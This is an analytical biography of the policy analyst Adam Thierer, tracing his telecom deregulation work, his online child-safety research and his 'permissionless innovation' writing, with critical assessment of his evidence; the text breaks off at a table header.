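# Adam Thierer's career in technology policy, from Heritage and Cato to Mercatus and R Street

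## Telephone deregulation and federalism at Heritage and Cato, 1991–2005

Adam Thierer is an American policy analyst who has argued since the early 1990s that governments should let people develop new technologies without first asking for approval. He has made that case while working for think tanks, first the Adam Smith Institute in London and then, in or near Washington, the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute, the Progress & Freedom Foundation, the Mercatus Center and the R Street Institute. He joined R Street in 2022, according to its profile *Adam Thierer*. He has a bachelor's degree in journalism and political science from Indiana University and a master's in international business management and trade theory from the University of Maryland, according to Cato Unbound, the Cato Institute's online magazine.

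In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, Thierer recalled that he missed out on a parliamentary internship in 1991 and stumbled into a job at the Adam Smith Institute instead. He worked on trade policy until one conversation about "this thing called the internet" turned him towards digital technology, which hardly anyone in Washington covered at the time. He put this down to "complete luck". By 1994 he was publishing papers mostly about telephone and cable companies, because they owned the wires.

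### The telephone system he set out to change

For most of the twentieth century, one company, AT&T, ran long-distance service and most local telephone lines in the United States. The Department of Justice brought an antitrust case against AT&T, which they settled in 1982. Under the settlement, which took effect in 1984, AT&T kept long distance and gave up its 22 local operating companies, which became seven regional firms, the "Baby Bells". Those firms had to connect every long-distance carrier to their customers. They could not sell long-distance service, make telephone equipment or, until 1991, deliver information services. Policymakers feared that a firm with a protected income from local calls would use that income to undercut rivals in other markets.

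Other rules kept telephone and cable companies out of each other's markets. Cities often gave one cable company an exclusive franchise, partly in return for local programming. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred telephone companies from carrying television in the early 1970s, and Congress wrote the ban into law in 1984. Federal and state rules kept most cable companies out of local telephone service. Thierer described these restrictions for legislators in *A Guide to Telecommunications Deregulation Legislation* (Heritage, June 1994), where he wrote that 97 percent of local markets had a cable monopoly.

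Regulators also controlled prices. Under the traditional method, rate-of-return regulation, a commission calculated the revenue a telephone company needed as R = O + rB, where O is operating cost, B is the company's invested capital (its "rate base") and r is the return the commission allows on that capital. Companies had little reason to cut costs, because they could expect the commission to cut their revenue to match. The FCC had begun to replace this method with price caps, which limit what a company charges and let its profit vary. Regulators also held down rural and residential prices, offset by higher prices for long-distance and business customers, so that every household could afford a telephone, a goal known as universal service.

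### The 1994 guide and the origins of the AT&T monopoly

When the guide appeared, Congress was considering three bills that together would have let the Baby Bells into long distance and manufacturing and allowed telephone and cable companies to compete. Thierer wanted both changes, and he called the ban on telephone companies carrying television the most serious obstacle to the "information highway". But he objected to the bills' conditions. The Senate bill required a Baby Bell to face "actual and demonstrable" competition in its home market before it could enter long distance, and the bills made companies run various new businesses through separate affiliates. Thierer thought such tests would mainly give incumbents a chance to lobby against newcomers.

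The long-distance companies wanted the tests because they had to pay the Baby Bells "access charges" to reach local customers. These charges made up almost half the cost of providing long-distance service, and a Baby Bell selling long distance would have been collecting them from its own competitors. Thierer answered that cellular networks and private fibre lines were already weakening the Baby Bells' local power, and that AT&T's planned merger with McCaw, the largest cellular company, would let it bypass their wires. In mid-1994 that bypass was still a forecast, as a judge had temporarily blocked the merger.

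Thierer's proposals went well beyond the bills. He wanted Congress to repeal the Cable Act of 1992, which had imposed price controls on cable television, and to phase out rate regulation at every level of government. He also wanted the radio spectrum to be privately owned, with no limit on how many stations a company could own, no antitrust challenges to mergers in the industry, and no caps on foreign ownership (then 25 percent of a telephone company and 20 percent of a radio licence). He cited a forecast by the WEFA Group, an economic forecasting firm, of 3.6 million extra jobs by 2003 and annual economic growth of 3.3 percent instead of 2.9. Thierer presented these gains as the effect of removing all telecommunications regulation, but the study he cited has a narrower title, *Economic Impact of Eliminating the Line-of-Business Restrictions on the Bell Companies*. An extra 0.4 percentage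 points a year is a large increase in national growth to expect from either change.

The policy list rested on a claim about history. Economists had long treated the telephone industry as a textbook natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than several. Laying cable and building switching stations costs a great deal before the first call, but the average cost per customer then falls as the network grows, so a newcomer cannot match the first firm's price. On this view, the technology creates the monopoly, and regulation keeps the monopolist from abusing it.

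Thierer argued that competition came first and government intervention followed. Patents protected the Bell companies until the late 1800s, and many rivals entered the market when that protection ended. By the turn of the century, he wrote, there were over 3,000 of them, with more than two hundred in each of Illinois, Indiana, Iowa, Missouri and Ohio. By 1907 non-Bell firms ran 51 percent of local telephone businesses. AT&T's average return on investment fell from 46 percent in the nineteenth century to 8 percent in the early twentieth. The Kingsbury Commitment, an agreement that supposedly restrained AT&T, then let the company swap local monopolies with the independents and connect to their networks instead of building competing lines. During the First World War the federal government took over the industry for a year and set long-distance rates by average cost, so callers in cities subsidised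 callers in the country. The Communications Act of 1934 made universal service national policy, and only a company of AT&T's size could afford to deliver it on those terms.

The figures support part of this argument, since rivals could enter the business once the patents no longer stopped them, and AT&T's profits fell when they did. But patents are themselves a government grant, so some of the drop from 46 to 8 percent simply reflects the end of that grant. The 51 percent is harder to use because Thierer's wording doesn't make clear whether it counts companies, telephones or customers, and a national share doesn't show how many towns had two networks to choose between. The figures also don't show that competition would have lasted. Natural-monopoly theory allows for many early rivals but predicts that they will later merge or fail, and government intervened before anyone could find out whether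 they would.

The case for universal service is also stronger than the guide's main text suggests. A farmhouse at the end of a long line costs more to serve than a city flat, and somebody has to pay the difference if the farmer is to get a telephone at the city price. Thierer conceded in an endnote that manipulating rates "probably did encourage rapid dissemination of service". But he objected that a regulator who orders cheap rural service needs a company big enough to absorb the loss, and then has a strong reason to protect that company from competitors. He cited economists' estimates that the distorted prices wasted between $1.5 billion and $10 billion a year.

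### The Telecommunications Act of 1996

Over the summer of 1994 the Senate bill grew from 106 pages to about 200, and Thierer gave up on it. In *Senator Dole's Welcome Proposal for Telecommunication Freedom* (1994) he backed a much shorter draft by Robert Dole, the Senate Republican leader. Dole's draft would have ended the AT&T settlement two years after enactment, repealed the 1992 Cable Act and replaced hidden subsidies with a single fund that every carrier paid into. Thierer still objected to the rule that rural customers should pay no more than urban ones. He argued that telephones would spread without subsidy, just as televisions had reached 91 percent of poor homes. The comparison is weak because a telephone of that period needed its own wire, while a television could receive its signal over the air.

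The Senate bill died that year, and Larry Pressler, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, produced another. Thierer graded it in *A Report Card on the Pressler Telecommunications Plan* (1995). He gave it an F for spectrum, which would stay under federal control, and an F for subsidies, which would grow as the FCC added services to an "evolving" definition of universal service. Foreign ownership got a C-plus. The only A went to the bill's rules for opening local networks, where Thierer wrote "None" under "Bad Points." A Baby Bell would have to meet a 14-point checklist, which included letting rivals use its lines, switches and poles and letting customers keep their numbers when they changed company. He liked the checklist because it gave the Baby Bells an incentive to open their home markets. The entry tests he had attacked the year before followed much the same logic, but they relied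 on a regulator's opinion instead of fixed criteria. He added that access duties should apply only to the old local monopolies, because in a competitive business such as cellular they would discourage firms from building their own networks.

Thierer objected to the arrangement because of a last-minute "public interest" test, which would let the FCC keep out a Baby Bell that had met all 14 points. He complained that Congress had never defined the term and that an agency whose workload depended on regulation would not hurry to end it. He wanted a timetable for closing the FCC, as Congress had closed the Civil Aeronautics Board after deregulating the airlines. Patricia Aufderheide, a communication scholar at American University, argued in *Competition and Commons* (2001) that the law that eventually passed did give the public interest a clear standard, because it made a competitive market the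 reason for regulators to hold back, although political conflict over the term continued.

The Telecommunications Act became law in February 1996. Eighteen months later, the FCC's outgoing chairman, Reed Hundt, asked in a speech whether it was working, and Thierer replied in *What's Next For Telecommunications Deregulation?* (1997) with "a resounding 'No.'" He blamed the FCC for issuing an order in August 1996 with detailed rules on what rivals should pay to use local networks, when under the Act companies were supposed to negotiate. He blamed Congress more, for leaving the agency so much discretion. He argued that if regulators set the price of access below cost, rivals would rent the incumbent's lines and never build their own, and the incumbent would stop improving lines it had to share at a loss. He proposed that the access rules expire on a strict timetable, and thought that if they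 had not worked within another three to five years, they never would.

That was one of 14 reforms. Others would have stopped Internet taxes and government controls on encryption, and turned telephone subsidies into vouchers for people in need. Apart from the 14, Thierer argued that a carrier offering a new service should face rules no stricter than those on its least regulated competitor. The model for all of it was the Internet Protection Act, a House bill to bar regulators from setting prices or technical standards for Internet services. A year and a half was a short trial for a law meant to undo a century of monopoly, and Thierer himself said lawsuits had put deregulation on hold. His evidence that the law had failed was largely the testimony of other critics.

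Thierer's view of network sharing then hardened. In *Broadband Telecommunications for the 21st Century* (1999), he called it "a regulatory cancer within the body of modern telecommunications law". Supporters had presented it as a temporary measure for local telephone exchanges, he wrote, but regulators were now making it permanent and trying to extend it to cable. He had set no time limit himself when he gave it an A in 1995. He argued that large fast-food chains would stop inventing sandwiches if they had to sell each new one to competitors at a steep discount. The analogy leaves out the history in his own 1994 guide, which describes how the local companies built their networks as protected monopolies with captive customers. It works better for new broadband lines, which companies were building at their own risk. Even there, Thierer granted that a network needs a very large investment up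 front and must reach nearly everyone to succeed, which are the starting premises of natural-monopoly theory.

### Federalism, preemption and *The Delicate Balance*

By 1999, some of the rules that bothered Thierer came from cities and states, which raised the question of who should remove them. Federalism is the division of power between the US national government and the states. Under preemption, federal law overrides state or local law. Congress can legislate only under a power the Constitution gives it. For economic matters, it usually relies on the Commerce Clause, which lets it regulate commerce "among the several states".

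Thierer wrote a book on federalism for Heritage, *The Delicate Balance* (1999), and adapted parts of it in *Federalism Reform* (January 1999), a paper with seven proposals for Congress. He was responding to a May 1998 executive order in which President Clinton gave federal agencies broad grounds for overriding the states. One was that states might hesitate to regulate businesses for fear of driving them away. Governors, mayors and members of both parties objected, and the White House suspended the order in August. To prevent any later president from trying again, Thierer wanted Congress to write into law a 1987 order by Ronald Reagan that allowed federal action limiting state discretion only where the constitutional authority was "clear and certain".

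Thierer's larger aim was to limit Congress itself. He held that the founders meant "commerce" as trade, not manufacturing or production, and "among the several states" as trade that actually crosses a state line. In his view, federal laws on crime, schools and much else failed that test. He asked Congress to put this definition into law, which would stop it from using a broader reading to preempt state law, and to name the constitutional clause authorising each bill. Any later Congress could undo these limits, and Thierer looked for outside enforcement, first from the courts and finally from the states. If milder reforms failed, he suggested letting two-thirds of the states strike down a federal law or regulation by passing resolutions against it over three to five years. He presented this as a long-term option and exempted foreign policy, national security and trade agreements.

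Thierer wanted the states left alone, but not when they obstructed trade. He quoted James Madison, who wrote in 1829 that the Commerce Clause was meant to prevent "injustice among the States themselves". For about a century, federal courts had been striking down state laws that interfered with interstate trade, even where Congress had passed no law, in a line of cases known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Some legal scholars called this judicial activism, since the Constitution gives the power to Congress and not to judges. Thierer thought these critics had a point about authority but were wrong about the results, because the rulings had kept the national market open. Following the law professor Michael DeBow, he proposed that Congress enact the rule itself, through a statute forbidding states to discriminate against out-of-state businesses.

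The two halves are consistent if Congress may remove state barriers to trade and do little else. Eight months later, Thierer asked for more. Regulators in Portland, Oregon, had told AT&T that it must give rivals access to its lines on regulated terms if it wanted the local cable franchise, and a federal court had sided with the city. With 30,000 local franchising authorities in the country, other cities were likely to follow. Thierer called for "a limited dose of federal preemption" to stop them, which would leave localities in control of zoning and rights of way and free to help people who could not afford service. But as he described it, Portland's condition did not depend on where AT&T was from, so a ban on discrimination would not have blocked it. To justify preempting it, he had to argue that broadband is interstate by nature because the same wires carry local and national traffic. That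 is a reasonable description of a network, but it justifies much broader preemption than his January argument did, since it covers nearly any local rule about a communications business. He would need a similarly broad justification for his later proposal of a moratorium on state AI laws.

### The Cato Institute, 2001–2005

Heritage's online archive labels Thierer a "Research Fellow in National Security Policy" on all these papers, but the signatures at the end of them give different titles. He signed as "Policy Analyst" in August 1994 and as "Alex C. Walker Fellow in Economic Policy" by May 1995, and both 1999 papers describe him as a former Walker Fellow. The archive is also unreliable about authorship. It lists the 1997 paper a second time under another name, as Olson (1997), *What's Next For Telecommunications Deregulation?*, although Thierer repeated its rule about the least regulated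 competitor almost word for word in his signed broadband paper. He was therefore publishing at Heritage, in economic policy, by June 1994. He had left the fellowship by January 1999, but Heritage kept publishing his work until at least that September.

Thierer joined Cato, a libertarian think tank, around the start of 2001. The technology journalist Tom Foremski reported in March 2005 that he was leaving "after four years", in *Leading Media Sector Think Tank Thinker Changes Think Tanks*. Cato's 2001 handbook, *Cato Policy Experts*, already lists him as director of telecommunications studies, with telecommunications, the Internet, privacy, antitrust and federalism as his subjects.

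Network sharing remained the main dispute. In May 2002 the Supreme Court ruled in *Verizon v. FCC* that regulators could keep forcing local telephone companies to share parts of their networks with rivals at heavily discounted rates. Thierer called the ruling a serious setback for deregulation in *Implications of the Supreme Court's Verizon v. FCC Decision* (2002). When he returned to Congress two years later to discuss replacing the 1996 Act, his testimony, *Thinking About the Next Telecom Act* (2004), reminded the committee that he had worked closely with its members a decade earlier, and spoke of a shared "frustration and disappointment" at how little they had achieved. Hundt, whose question he had answered bluntly in 1997, testified alongside him at a U.S. Senate hearing during the same Congress. In February 2005 Lawrence Gasman, a senior fellow at Cato, wrote in *Who Killed Telecom?*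 that the rules he blamed for the industry's collapse now looked likely to fail legal challenges.

Thierer produced three books at Cato with a colleague, Wayne Crews, who had attacked "open access" in the electricity industry before Thierer joined. *What's Yours Is Mine: Open Access and the Rise of Infrastructure Socialism* (2003) continues the Heritage papers. It argues that forcing a company to share its network takes away the owner's property rights and, with them, the reason to build. The other two books are edited collections, so their arguments are not all his. *Copy Fights* (2002) brought together free-market writers who disagreed about copyright. Some saw it as property like any other, and others as a monopoly granted by the state. Thierer's usual principles do not settle that disagreement. *Who Rules the Net?* (2003) covered jurisdiction, the problem of whose law applies to a website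 that people can read in every country. This is the Portland problem on a world scale, except that no body like Congress can preempt the governments in conflict.

While at Cato, Thierer also helped start the Technology Liberation Front, a group blog whose stated purpose was "keeping politicians' hands off the 'net". In a later post on the blog, his fellow bloggers called him "the driving force" behind its creation. The blog let him publish independently of his employer, and he kept writing there after he changed jobs. In March 2005 he left Cato for the Progress & Freedom Foundation to run its new Center for Digital Media Freedom.

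## Online safety work and the presidency of the Progress & Freedom Foundation, 2005–2010

The Progress & Freedom Foundation (PFF) was a market-oriented think tank in Washington. George Keyworth and others founded it in 1993 to study what they called the digital revolution. Its best-known event was the Aspen Summit, an annual meeting of policymakers and technology writers. Thierer had worked with PFF almost from the start. While at Heritage he co-wrote its first major book, *The Telecom Revolution: An American Opportunity* (1995), according to Benton's *Thierer Named PFF President*. In 2005 he came to run the Center for Digital Media Freedom, where he described his aim as the greatest possible freedom "both in an economic sense and a speech sense". He opposed limits on how many media outlets a company could own and on what those outlets could carry.

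### *Media Myths*

Federal rules capped the number of broadcast stations one company could own and restricted common ownership of outlets such as a newspaper and a television station in the same city. The FCC voted in 2003 to relax these limits, and a federal appeals court sent most of the changes back to the agency a year later. Supporters of the limits feared that a few conglomerates would control the news.

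Thierer answered them in *Media Myths: Making Sense of the Debate over Media Ownership* (2005), which drew on Senate testimony he had given in September 2004 while still at the Cato Institute, which published it. In the testimony, he reduced the dispute to whether citizens had more news, information and entertainment to choose from than in the past. He thought they plainly did, whoever owned the outlets. A blog post, *Media Monopoly?* (2005), describes a paper in which he and a colleague, Dan English, found that Time Warner, News Corp., Clear Channel, Comcast and Viacom had lost 52 percent of their stock-market value in five years. The argument was that investors would pay more for companies on their way to a monopoly. But the five years began in 2000, near the top of a stock-market boom, and a company without rivals can also lose value if investors expect its profits to fall.

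In a comment on MediaCitizen's *Sock Puppet Revue* (2005), Mark Cooper of the Consumer Federation of America disputed a study by the media researcher Benjamin Compaine that Thierer had just praised as "conclusive proof" of a competitive market. Compaine put five companies' prime-time share at 51 percent of households. Cooper pointed out that about 40 percent of households had the television off at any given hour. Dividing 51 by the remaining 60 percent gives the five companies 85 percent of the audience.

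Cooper added that most of Compaine's evidence concerned entertainment, and that the little about news was almost all national. "You cannot learn much about Minneapolis in the New York Times," he wrote. This objection is harder for Thierer to answer than the arithmetic, because a household can gain hundreds of channels and still have only one newsroom covering its city council.

### The foundation's funders

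The post Cooper was commenting on, by Timothy Karr, was mainly about PFF's funding. Karr called Thierer a "sock puppet" for the foundation's corporate backers, among whom he listed Disney, NBC, Time Warner, Viacom, Vivendi and the cable industry's trade association. TV Technology's *Former Media Bureau Chief Ferree to Lead Think Tank* later named Microsoft, Clear Channel, CBS, Disney, Google and both satellite radio companies as backers. Several of these companies owned stations or networks and stood to gain from looser ownership limits. Karr objected that reporters were quoting Thierer as an independent expert without telling readers who paid for his work.

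Thierer sent a long reply, which Karr published. He said that PFF disclosed its supporters, while many groups on the left did not. Intel gave PFF money even though the two disagreed about city-run wireless networks. Some broadcasters also gave money, although PFF wanted to end "must carry", the rule that requires cable systems to carry local stations. A colleague, Patrick Ross, added that donors paid into the general budget and did not commission particular studies. Thierer also cited his work with the American Civil Liberties Union and other left-leaning groups against indecency rules for cable and satellite television. This is his weakest example, since the cable and media companies on Karr's list had their own reasons to oppose such rules. The Intel and must-carry examples are better evidence because PFF argued against its donors' interests.

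Karr then narrowed the charge. He accepted that Thierer believed what he wrote, and asked only that journalists mention the funding. Thierer answered that they already did so "all the time", and that he wanted the same treatment for the Brookings Institution and the New America Foundation. His record supports his sincerity, since he had called for an end to limits on station ownership in 1994, eleven years before PFF hired him. But his reply did not address how companies can influence a debate by paying people who already agree with them, whose views then get more research and publicity than they otherwise would.

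### Parental controls before regulation

Thierer's largest project at PFF was *Parental Controls and Online Child Protection: A Survey of Tools and Methods*, which first appeared in June 2007. He published a major update every year. The fourth version had more than 250 pages and 725 references, as he announced in the Technology Liberation Front's *Parental Controls and Online Child Protection* (2009).

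He set out the argument on the same blog, in *New Book on Parental Controls and Online Child Protection* (2007). Parents' only technical control had once been the off button. By 2007 they also had the V-chip, which blocks television programmes by rating, along with Internet filters, monitoring software, and locks on phones and game consoles. Video recorders let them build up a library of programmes they liked and decide when their children watched them. Thierer argued that many families used these tools as a backup to household rules about what children could watch or play, where, for how long and on what conditions, such as finishing homework first. He thought such rules could work better than software. He considered education most important, because no tool could replace teaching children and parents to judge media for themselves, and he wanted government to help with that teaching. He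 thought that the dangers of social networks were greatly overstated and that compulsory age checks, data retention and website labels would not help.

Putting household measures first also matters in court. Under the First Amendment, a law that restricts lawful speech because of its content must generally be the least restrictive way to achieve its purpose. The Supreme Court relied on that principle in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) when it struck down a ban on indecent material online. If parents can block what they dislike at home, Congress will struggle to justify blocking it for everyone. Thierer called the tools in his survey a "less restrictive alternative to government regulation", and a long list of them helps anyone challenging such a law.

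Many parents, though, left the tools switched off, which Thierer called "one of the great mysteries of the parental controls debate" (quoted in NetFamilyNews, 2007). The low use did no harm if these families managed well enough with household rules, but the tools gave children no protection if their parents found the controls confusing or weren't paying attention. Thierer added a section to the fourth version on how many households really needed the tools.

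John Palfrey, a Harvard law professor, wanted to put some of the responsibility on websites. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from liability for what their users post. In *Born Digital*, a book with Urs Gasser, Palfrey suggested that Congress amend Section 230 to let people sue services for negligence, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *John Palfrey and Adam Thierer on Section 230*. A court could then consider whether a site had taken reasonable care. Thierer liked the book but not this proposal, and the two debated it on Ars Technica in March 2009, as he recounted in *The Future of Sec. 230 and Online Immunity* (2009). That summer he added to his survey a section on the dangers of "deputizing the online middleman". Unlike household tools, a duty of care would protect children whose parents do nothing, but it would also give a site that fears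 lawsuits a reason to delete lawful posts or shut out minors.

### The Harvard task force

Palfrey and Thierer had already spent 2008 on the same panel. State attorneys general, worried about sexual predators, had been pressing MySpace and Facebook to verify their users' ages. In January 2008, MySpace and 49 attorneys general agreed to set up a task force to find and develop online safety tools, with a focus on "online identity authentication tools", according to the Berkman Center, the Harvard institute that ran it. MySpace invited the members, which were 29 organisations, most of them companies. Palfrey chaired the task force, and Thierer represented PFF.

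The Internet Safety Technical Task Force published its report, *Enhancing Child Safety and Online Technologies*, in December 2008. It found that bullying and harassment, mostly by other young people, were the most frequent threats to minors. A child's psychology and family life predicted risk better than the sites the child used. Technical advisers reviewed 40 products and found many promising, but nearly all raised privacy or security problems. The task force advised the attorneys general not to endorse any one technology or set of technologies.

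Thierer thought his colleagues should have gone further and explained why compulsory age verification would make children less safe. In his closing statement to the Internet Safety Technical Task Force he listed five problems:

- Age checks would not stop bullying, because most of the bullies are children themselves.
- Checks can work where people are buying something or, as on dating sites, want others to know who they are. Most users of social networks want to reveal as little as possible.
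- Few records exist for checking a minor's identity. An older child could lend a login to a younger one, and a predator could use his own child's.
- A broad definition of "social networking site" might cover games and hobby forums, and users could move to less accountable sites abroad.
- The checks would make it harder for minors to speak online, and would collect personal details that many parents tell their children never to post.

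Sentinel, a member company that sold age verification, supported Thierer on the practical points. It had refused to sell the service to sites where adults and minors mix, and said the decision had cost it money. Two other sellers disagreed. IDology argued that age checks would help against sexual solicitation and unsuitable content, and that even a small percentage of risk on such large sites meant millions of people. Aristotle complained that the task force had never asked for MySpace's data on more than 50,000 convicted sex offenders found on the site. Both companies had a product to sell, but there was a real gap in the evidence. The task force acknowledged that much of the research on predators predated social networks. Thierer nevertheless wrote, in *Internet Safety Technical Task Force Releases Final Report* (2009), that the researchers had "conclusively proved" that the main problem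 was peer harassment, not adult predation. They had shown that harassment was more common, but not which problem does more harm.

Some of the other material complicated the case for his own remedy. Larry Magid and Anne Collier of ConnectSafely, a safety organisation, noted that the parents of the children most at risk rarely install controls. The task force also credited the attorneys general with much of the new safety work at social networks. Thierer summed up his position as "Education, not regulation, is the key", but some of the voluntary measures he preferred had come about under pressure from officials who wanted regulation.

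The Family Online Safety Institute, another member of the task force, gave Thierer its Award for Outstanding Achievement in 2008, according to the R Street Institute. The award was new that year and went to individuals committed to a safer Internet (Family Online Safety Institute, 2008). The safety institute's members included Google, Microsoft, MySpace and Verizon, so the award is better evidence of his standing with the industry than with those who wanted to regulate it.

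### The federal working group

In October 2008 Congress ordered a study by an Online Safety and Technology Working Group of up to 30 members. Congress asked the group to review safety education, parental controls, the reporting of child pornography, and how long companies kept records that might help investigators. Thierer chaired the subcommittee on parental controls, whose findings appeared in the group's 2010 report, *Youth Safety on a Living Internet*.

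The subcommittee judged that the market worked fairly well for people who understood basic computer security. Other parents found the range of products confusing, and most software could only allow or block an entire social network. Members agreed that few people change default settings, so the manufacturer's choice of defaults matters a great deal. They also agreed that government should not set the defaults, but they disagreed over whether companies should make them strict and let parents loosen them. They advised government to avoid "inflexible, top-down technological mandates" and to fund education.

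The subcommittee also concluded that technical tools "can supplement, but can never supplant" education, nearly the same words Thierer had used in his Harvard statement. His ideas thus reached Congress, though through a subcommittee he led. Its evidence was limited. Officials said the Paperwork Reduction Act barred it from soliciting outside submissions, most of its speakers came from companies or trade associations, and it did not test the products. One member of the working group, Jeremy Geigle of the Arizona Family Council, argued that Internet providers should have a duty to protect children, because many parents who knew they should use filters did not.

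While the group was working, Thierer published a PFF paper, *Five Online Safety Task Forces Agree*, which he introduced on the Technology Liberation Front. He found that five earlier panels, including the Harvard one he had sat on, all favoured education, empowerment and self-regulation. Their agreement was looser than his title suggests. In its 2002 study, one of the five, the National Research Council compared technology to a fence around a swimming pool and education to swimming lessons, but it also called public policy important.

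### President for a year

PFF made Thierer its president in October 2009. He succeeded Ken Ferree, a former head of the FCC's Media Bureau, who stayed on as a senior fellow and board member. That month Thierer published a paper on net neutrality, the principle that Internet carriers should treat all traffic alike. *Net Neutrality, Slippery Slopes & High-Tech Mutually Assured Destruction* (Szoka and Thierer, 2009) began with Milton Friedman's complaint that businesses had a "suicidal impulse" to persecute their competitors. PFF opposed net neutrality rules although Google, one of its listed supporters, was a leading advocate of them. Cable companies, which were also donors, opposed the rules, so PFF could hardly take a position that displeased all its donors.

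In May 2010 he moderated a PFF debate on whether government should help struggling news organisations, published as *Can Government Help Save the Press?* (Thierer, Firestone and colleagues, 2010). He invited people who disagreed with him, including Andrew Schwartzman, a longtime advocate of public-interest duties for broadcasters. Ellen Goodman, who was advising the FCC on the future of media, said people agreed most widely that local newsgathering had shrunk. She left open whether the loss was temporary or a lasting gap in the market. Five years earlier, Cooper had based his objection to the case for media abundance on local news.

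In September PFF joined four other groups in asking Congress to update the 1986 electronic privacy law, which let police obtain some messages stored online without a warrant. It also filed a Supreme Court brief supporting video game makers in a case about a California law restricting the sale of violent games to minors. The Court struck the law down in 2011.

On Thursday 30 September 2010, Thierer announced that PFF was ceasing all operations immediately. He wrote on the Technology Liberation Front that the closure came after "5 presidents in 5 years and steadily declining support". Broadband Breakfast's *Progress and Freedom Foundation Closes Shop* (2010) dates the shutdown to Friday 1 October. Eggerton reported in *Progress and Freedom Foundation Closes Doors* that the staff had recently shrunk to six, and that the others had resigned or lost their jobs in the previous couple of weeks.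 "We can't be a think tank without somebody paying the bills," Thierer told him that Thursday afternoon, an hour before he expected to leave the office as "the last man out". Thierer joined the Mercatus Center in November.

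## Permissionless innovation at the Mercatus Center, 2010–2022

The Mercatus Center is a free-market think tank on George Mason University's campus in Arlington, Virginia. Richard Fink founded it in 1980 at Rutgers University as the Center for the Study of Market Processes. It moved to George Mason in the mid-1980s, after the Koch family gave the university more than $30 million. It took its present name in 1999. Mercatus calls itself a "university source" of market-oriented ideas and trains graduate students, but private donors fund it and its staff are independent of the university. The Kochs have been major donors since the mid-1980s, and Charles Koch is an emeritus member of the board. Much of the center's work aims to reduce federal regulation. When the White House budget office asked in 2001 which rules it should revise or scrap, Mercatus sent 44 of the 71 proposals the office received.

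Thierer joined Mercatus as a senior research fellow in November 2010, weeks after the Progress & Freedom Foundation closed. Eggerton reported in *Thierer Joins George Mason Mercatus Center* that he would cover media, free speech and the Internet, with a focus on online advertising rules, privacy and e-commerce. Over the next 12 years he extended his case against Internet regulation to drones, 3D printing, medical devices and AI.

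### Technopanics

In 2008 Thierer had argued that fears about predators on MySpace were out of proportion. He developed that argument into a general theory in a law review article, *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013). He defined a "technopanic" as an intense public, political and academic response to new media or technology, especially when young people use it. He adapted the idea from "moral panic", a term for episodes in which the press, politicians and experts come to treat some group or habit as a threat to society.

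Following Douglas Walton, a writer on argumentation, Thierer broke the typical "fear appeal" into three steps. A speaker describes something frightening, claims that a choice will cause it, and concludes that nobody should make that choice. His main example was violent video games, which critics said children should not play because the games made them violent. Thierer answered that researchers still disputed the link, that a violent child's family or mental state might explain the behaviour, and that children react differently to the same game. He added that even if some games harmed some children, parents could screen or discuss the games, so a general ban did not follow.

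He also borrowed the term "threat inflation" from foreign policy scholars, who use it when elites stir up more concern than "a disinterested analysis would justify". He saw it in warnings of a "digital Pearl Harbor". The causes he listed included nostalgia, the news value of alarm, and special interests that profit from fear.

These motives explain why people might exaggerate a danger, but showing that anyone has exaggerated a particular danger requires first estimating it. Thierer's answer on video games does address the evidence. A catastrophic cyber-attack is harder to judge this way, because the lack of past cases is weak evidence about the chance of a rare event.

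### The default rule

Thierer's best-known book grew out of the article's last theme, the danger of letting fear set policy. He published *Permissionless Innovation* in 2014 and a longer edition in 2016. The book opens with what he called the "permission question", whether inventors must get officials' approval before they develop and release something new. He argued that the law should normally leave people free to try new products and ways of doing business. In his view, an invention should go ahead unless someone makes a compelling case that it will seriously harm society, and people can deal with any problems later.

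Thierer contrasted permissionless innovation with the precautionary principle, which he defined as the belief that governments should restrict an innovation until its developers prove it will cause no harm. The two rules put the burden of proof on opposite sides. Thierer did not invent the phrase "permissionless innovation" and said he could not find out who had. Vint Cerf, one of the Internet's designers, had already used it to explain the network's economic success.

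Much of Thierer's reasoning comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who attacked "trial without error" in *Searching for Safety* (1988). Wildavsky argued that people who must know the outcome before they act can never act. He also argued that inaction is not safe, because existing hazards go on causing harm that a new product might have reduced. Thierer added that this loss is hard to see, since nobody can identify the patients whom an uninvented device would have saved.

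Thierer's main historical evidence was the Internet. The government banned commercial use of it until the early 1990s. A 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that sending e-mail for profit over ARPAnet, the Internet's forerunner, was illegal. Online shops, search engines and social networks followed once the ban was lifted. Thierer credited several policies of the 1990s, including a Clinton administration framework under which the private sector was to lead. He also praised the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which he had judged a failure in 1997, because it did not regulate the Internet like older media and included Section 230, the liability shield for websites.

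The example shows that a restriction can block large benefits without anyone noticing. But the ban on commerce was meant to reserve a government network for government business, not to protect safety, so its removal is weak evidence of what happens when officials relax rules meant to prevent injury.

### A connected device under both rules

Thierer examined the "Internet of Things", everyday objects with sensors and network connections. A strict precautionary rule would require the maker of a home security camera, for example, to convince regulators that the device was safe and that strangers could not watch its footage before selling it. That would take time and money, and some companies would not bother. Thierer saw this happening in medicine, where the Food and Drug Administration must approve many products. He quoted the investor Tim Chang, who had never backed a company that needed the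 agency's review.

Under Thierer's rule, the maker can sell the camera immediately, and existing law applies afterwards. If an owner spies on a neighbour, the neighbour can use "Peeping Tom" laws or sue for invasion of privacy. If the camera catches fire, federal safety rules and product liability apply. If the company promised to protect recordings and did not, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue it for deceiving customers. Officials may also teach people about the risks, promote encryption and recommend secure designs, but should not make those designs compulsory. He likewise advised the Senate Commerce Committee to prefer education and "targeted enforcement of existing legal mechanisms" to new regulation.

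These remedies work best when the victim can identify both the injury and the company responsible. But an insecure camera may harm someone other than its owner, for example if attackers take over thousands of cameras to flood a website with traffic. The cameras' owners may never notice, and the website's operator may not know whom to sue. The benefits Thierer set against such risks were forecasts, including one from Cisco, which sells networking equipment, of $14.4 trillion in profits between 2013 and 2022.

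Privacy, one of the subjects Mercatus had hired him to study, fits the scheme least well. *Privacy Law's Precautionary Principle Problem* (2014) had applied Thierer's argument to it. In the book he wrote that serious harms from data collection mostly involved health and financial records, which the law already covered, and that critics "almost never" substantiated other harms. But people may not know that a company has sold their data, in which case they cannot produce the evidence.

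### When precaution makes sense

Readers of the first edition of *Permissionless Innovation* mostly wanted to know when Thierer would accept preemptive regulation. He answered in a new section of the 2016 edition by listing contrasting kinds of harm.

| Precaution might make sense when harm is | It generally doesn't when harm is |
| --- | --- |
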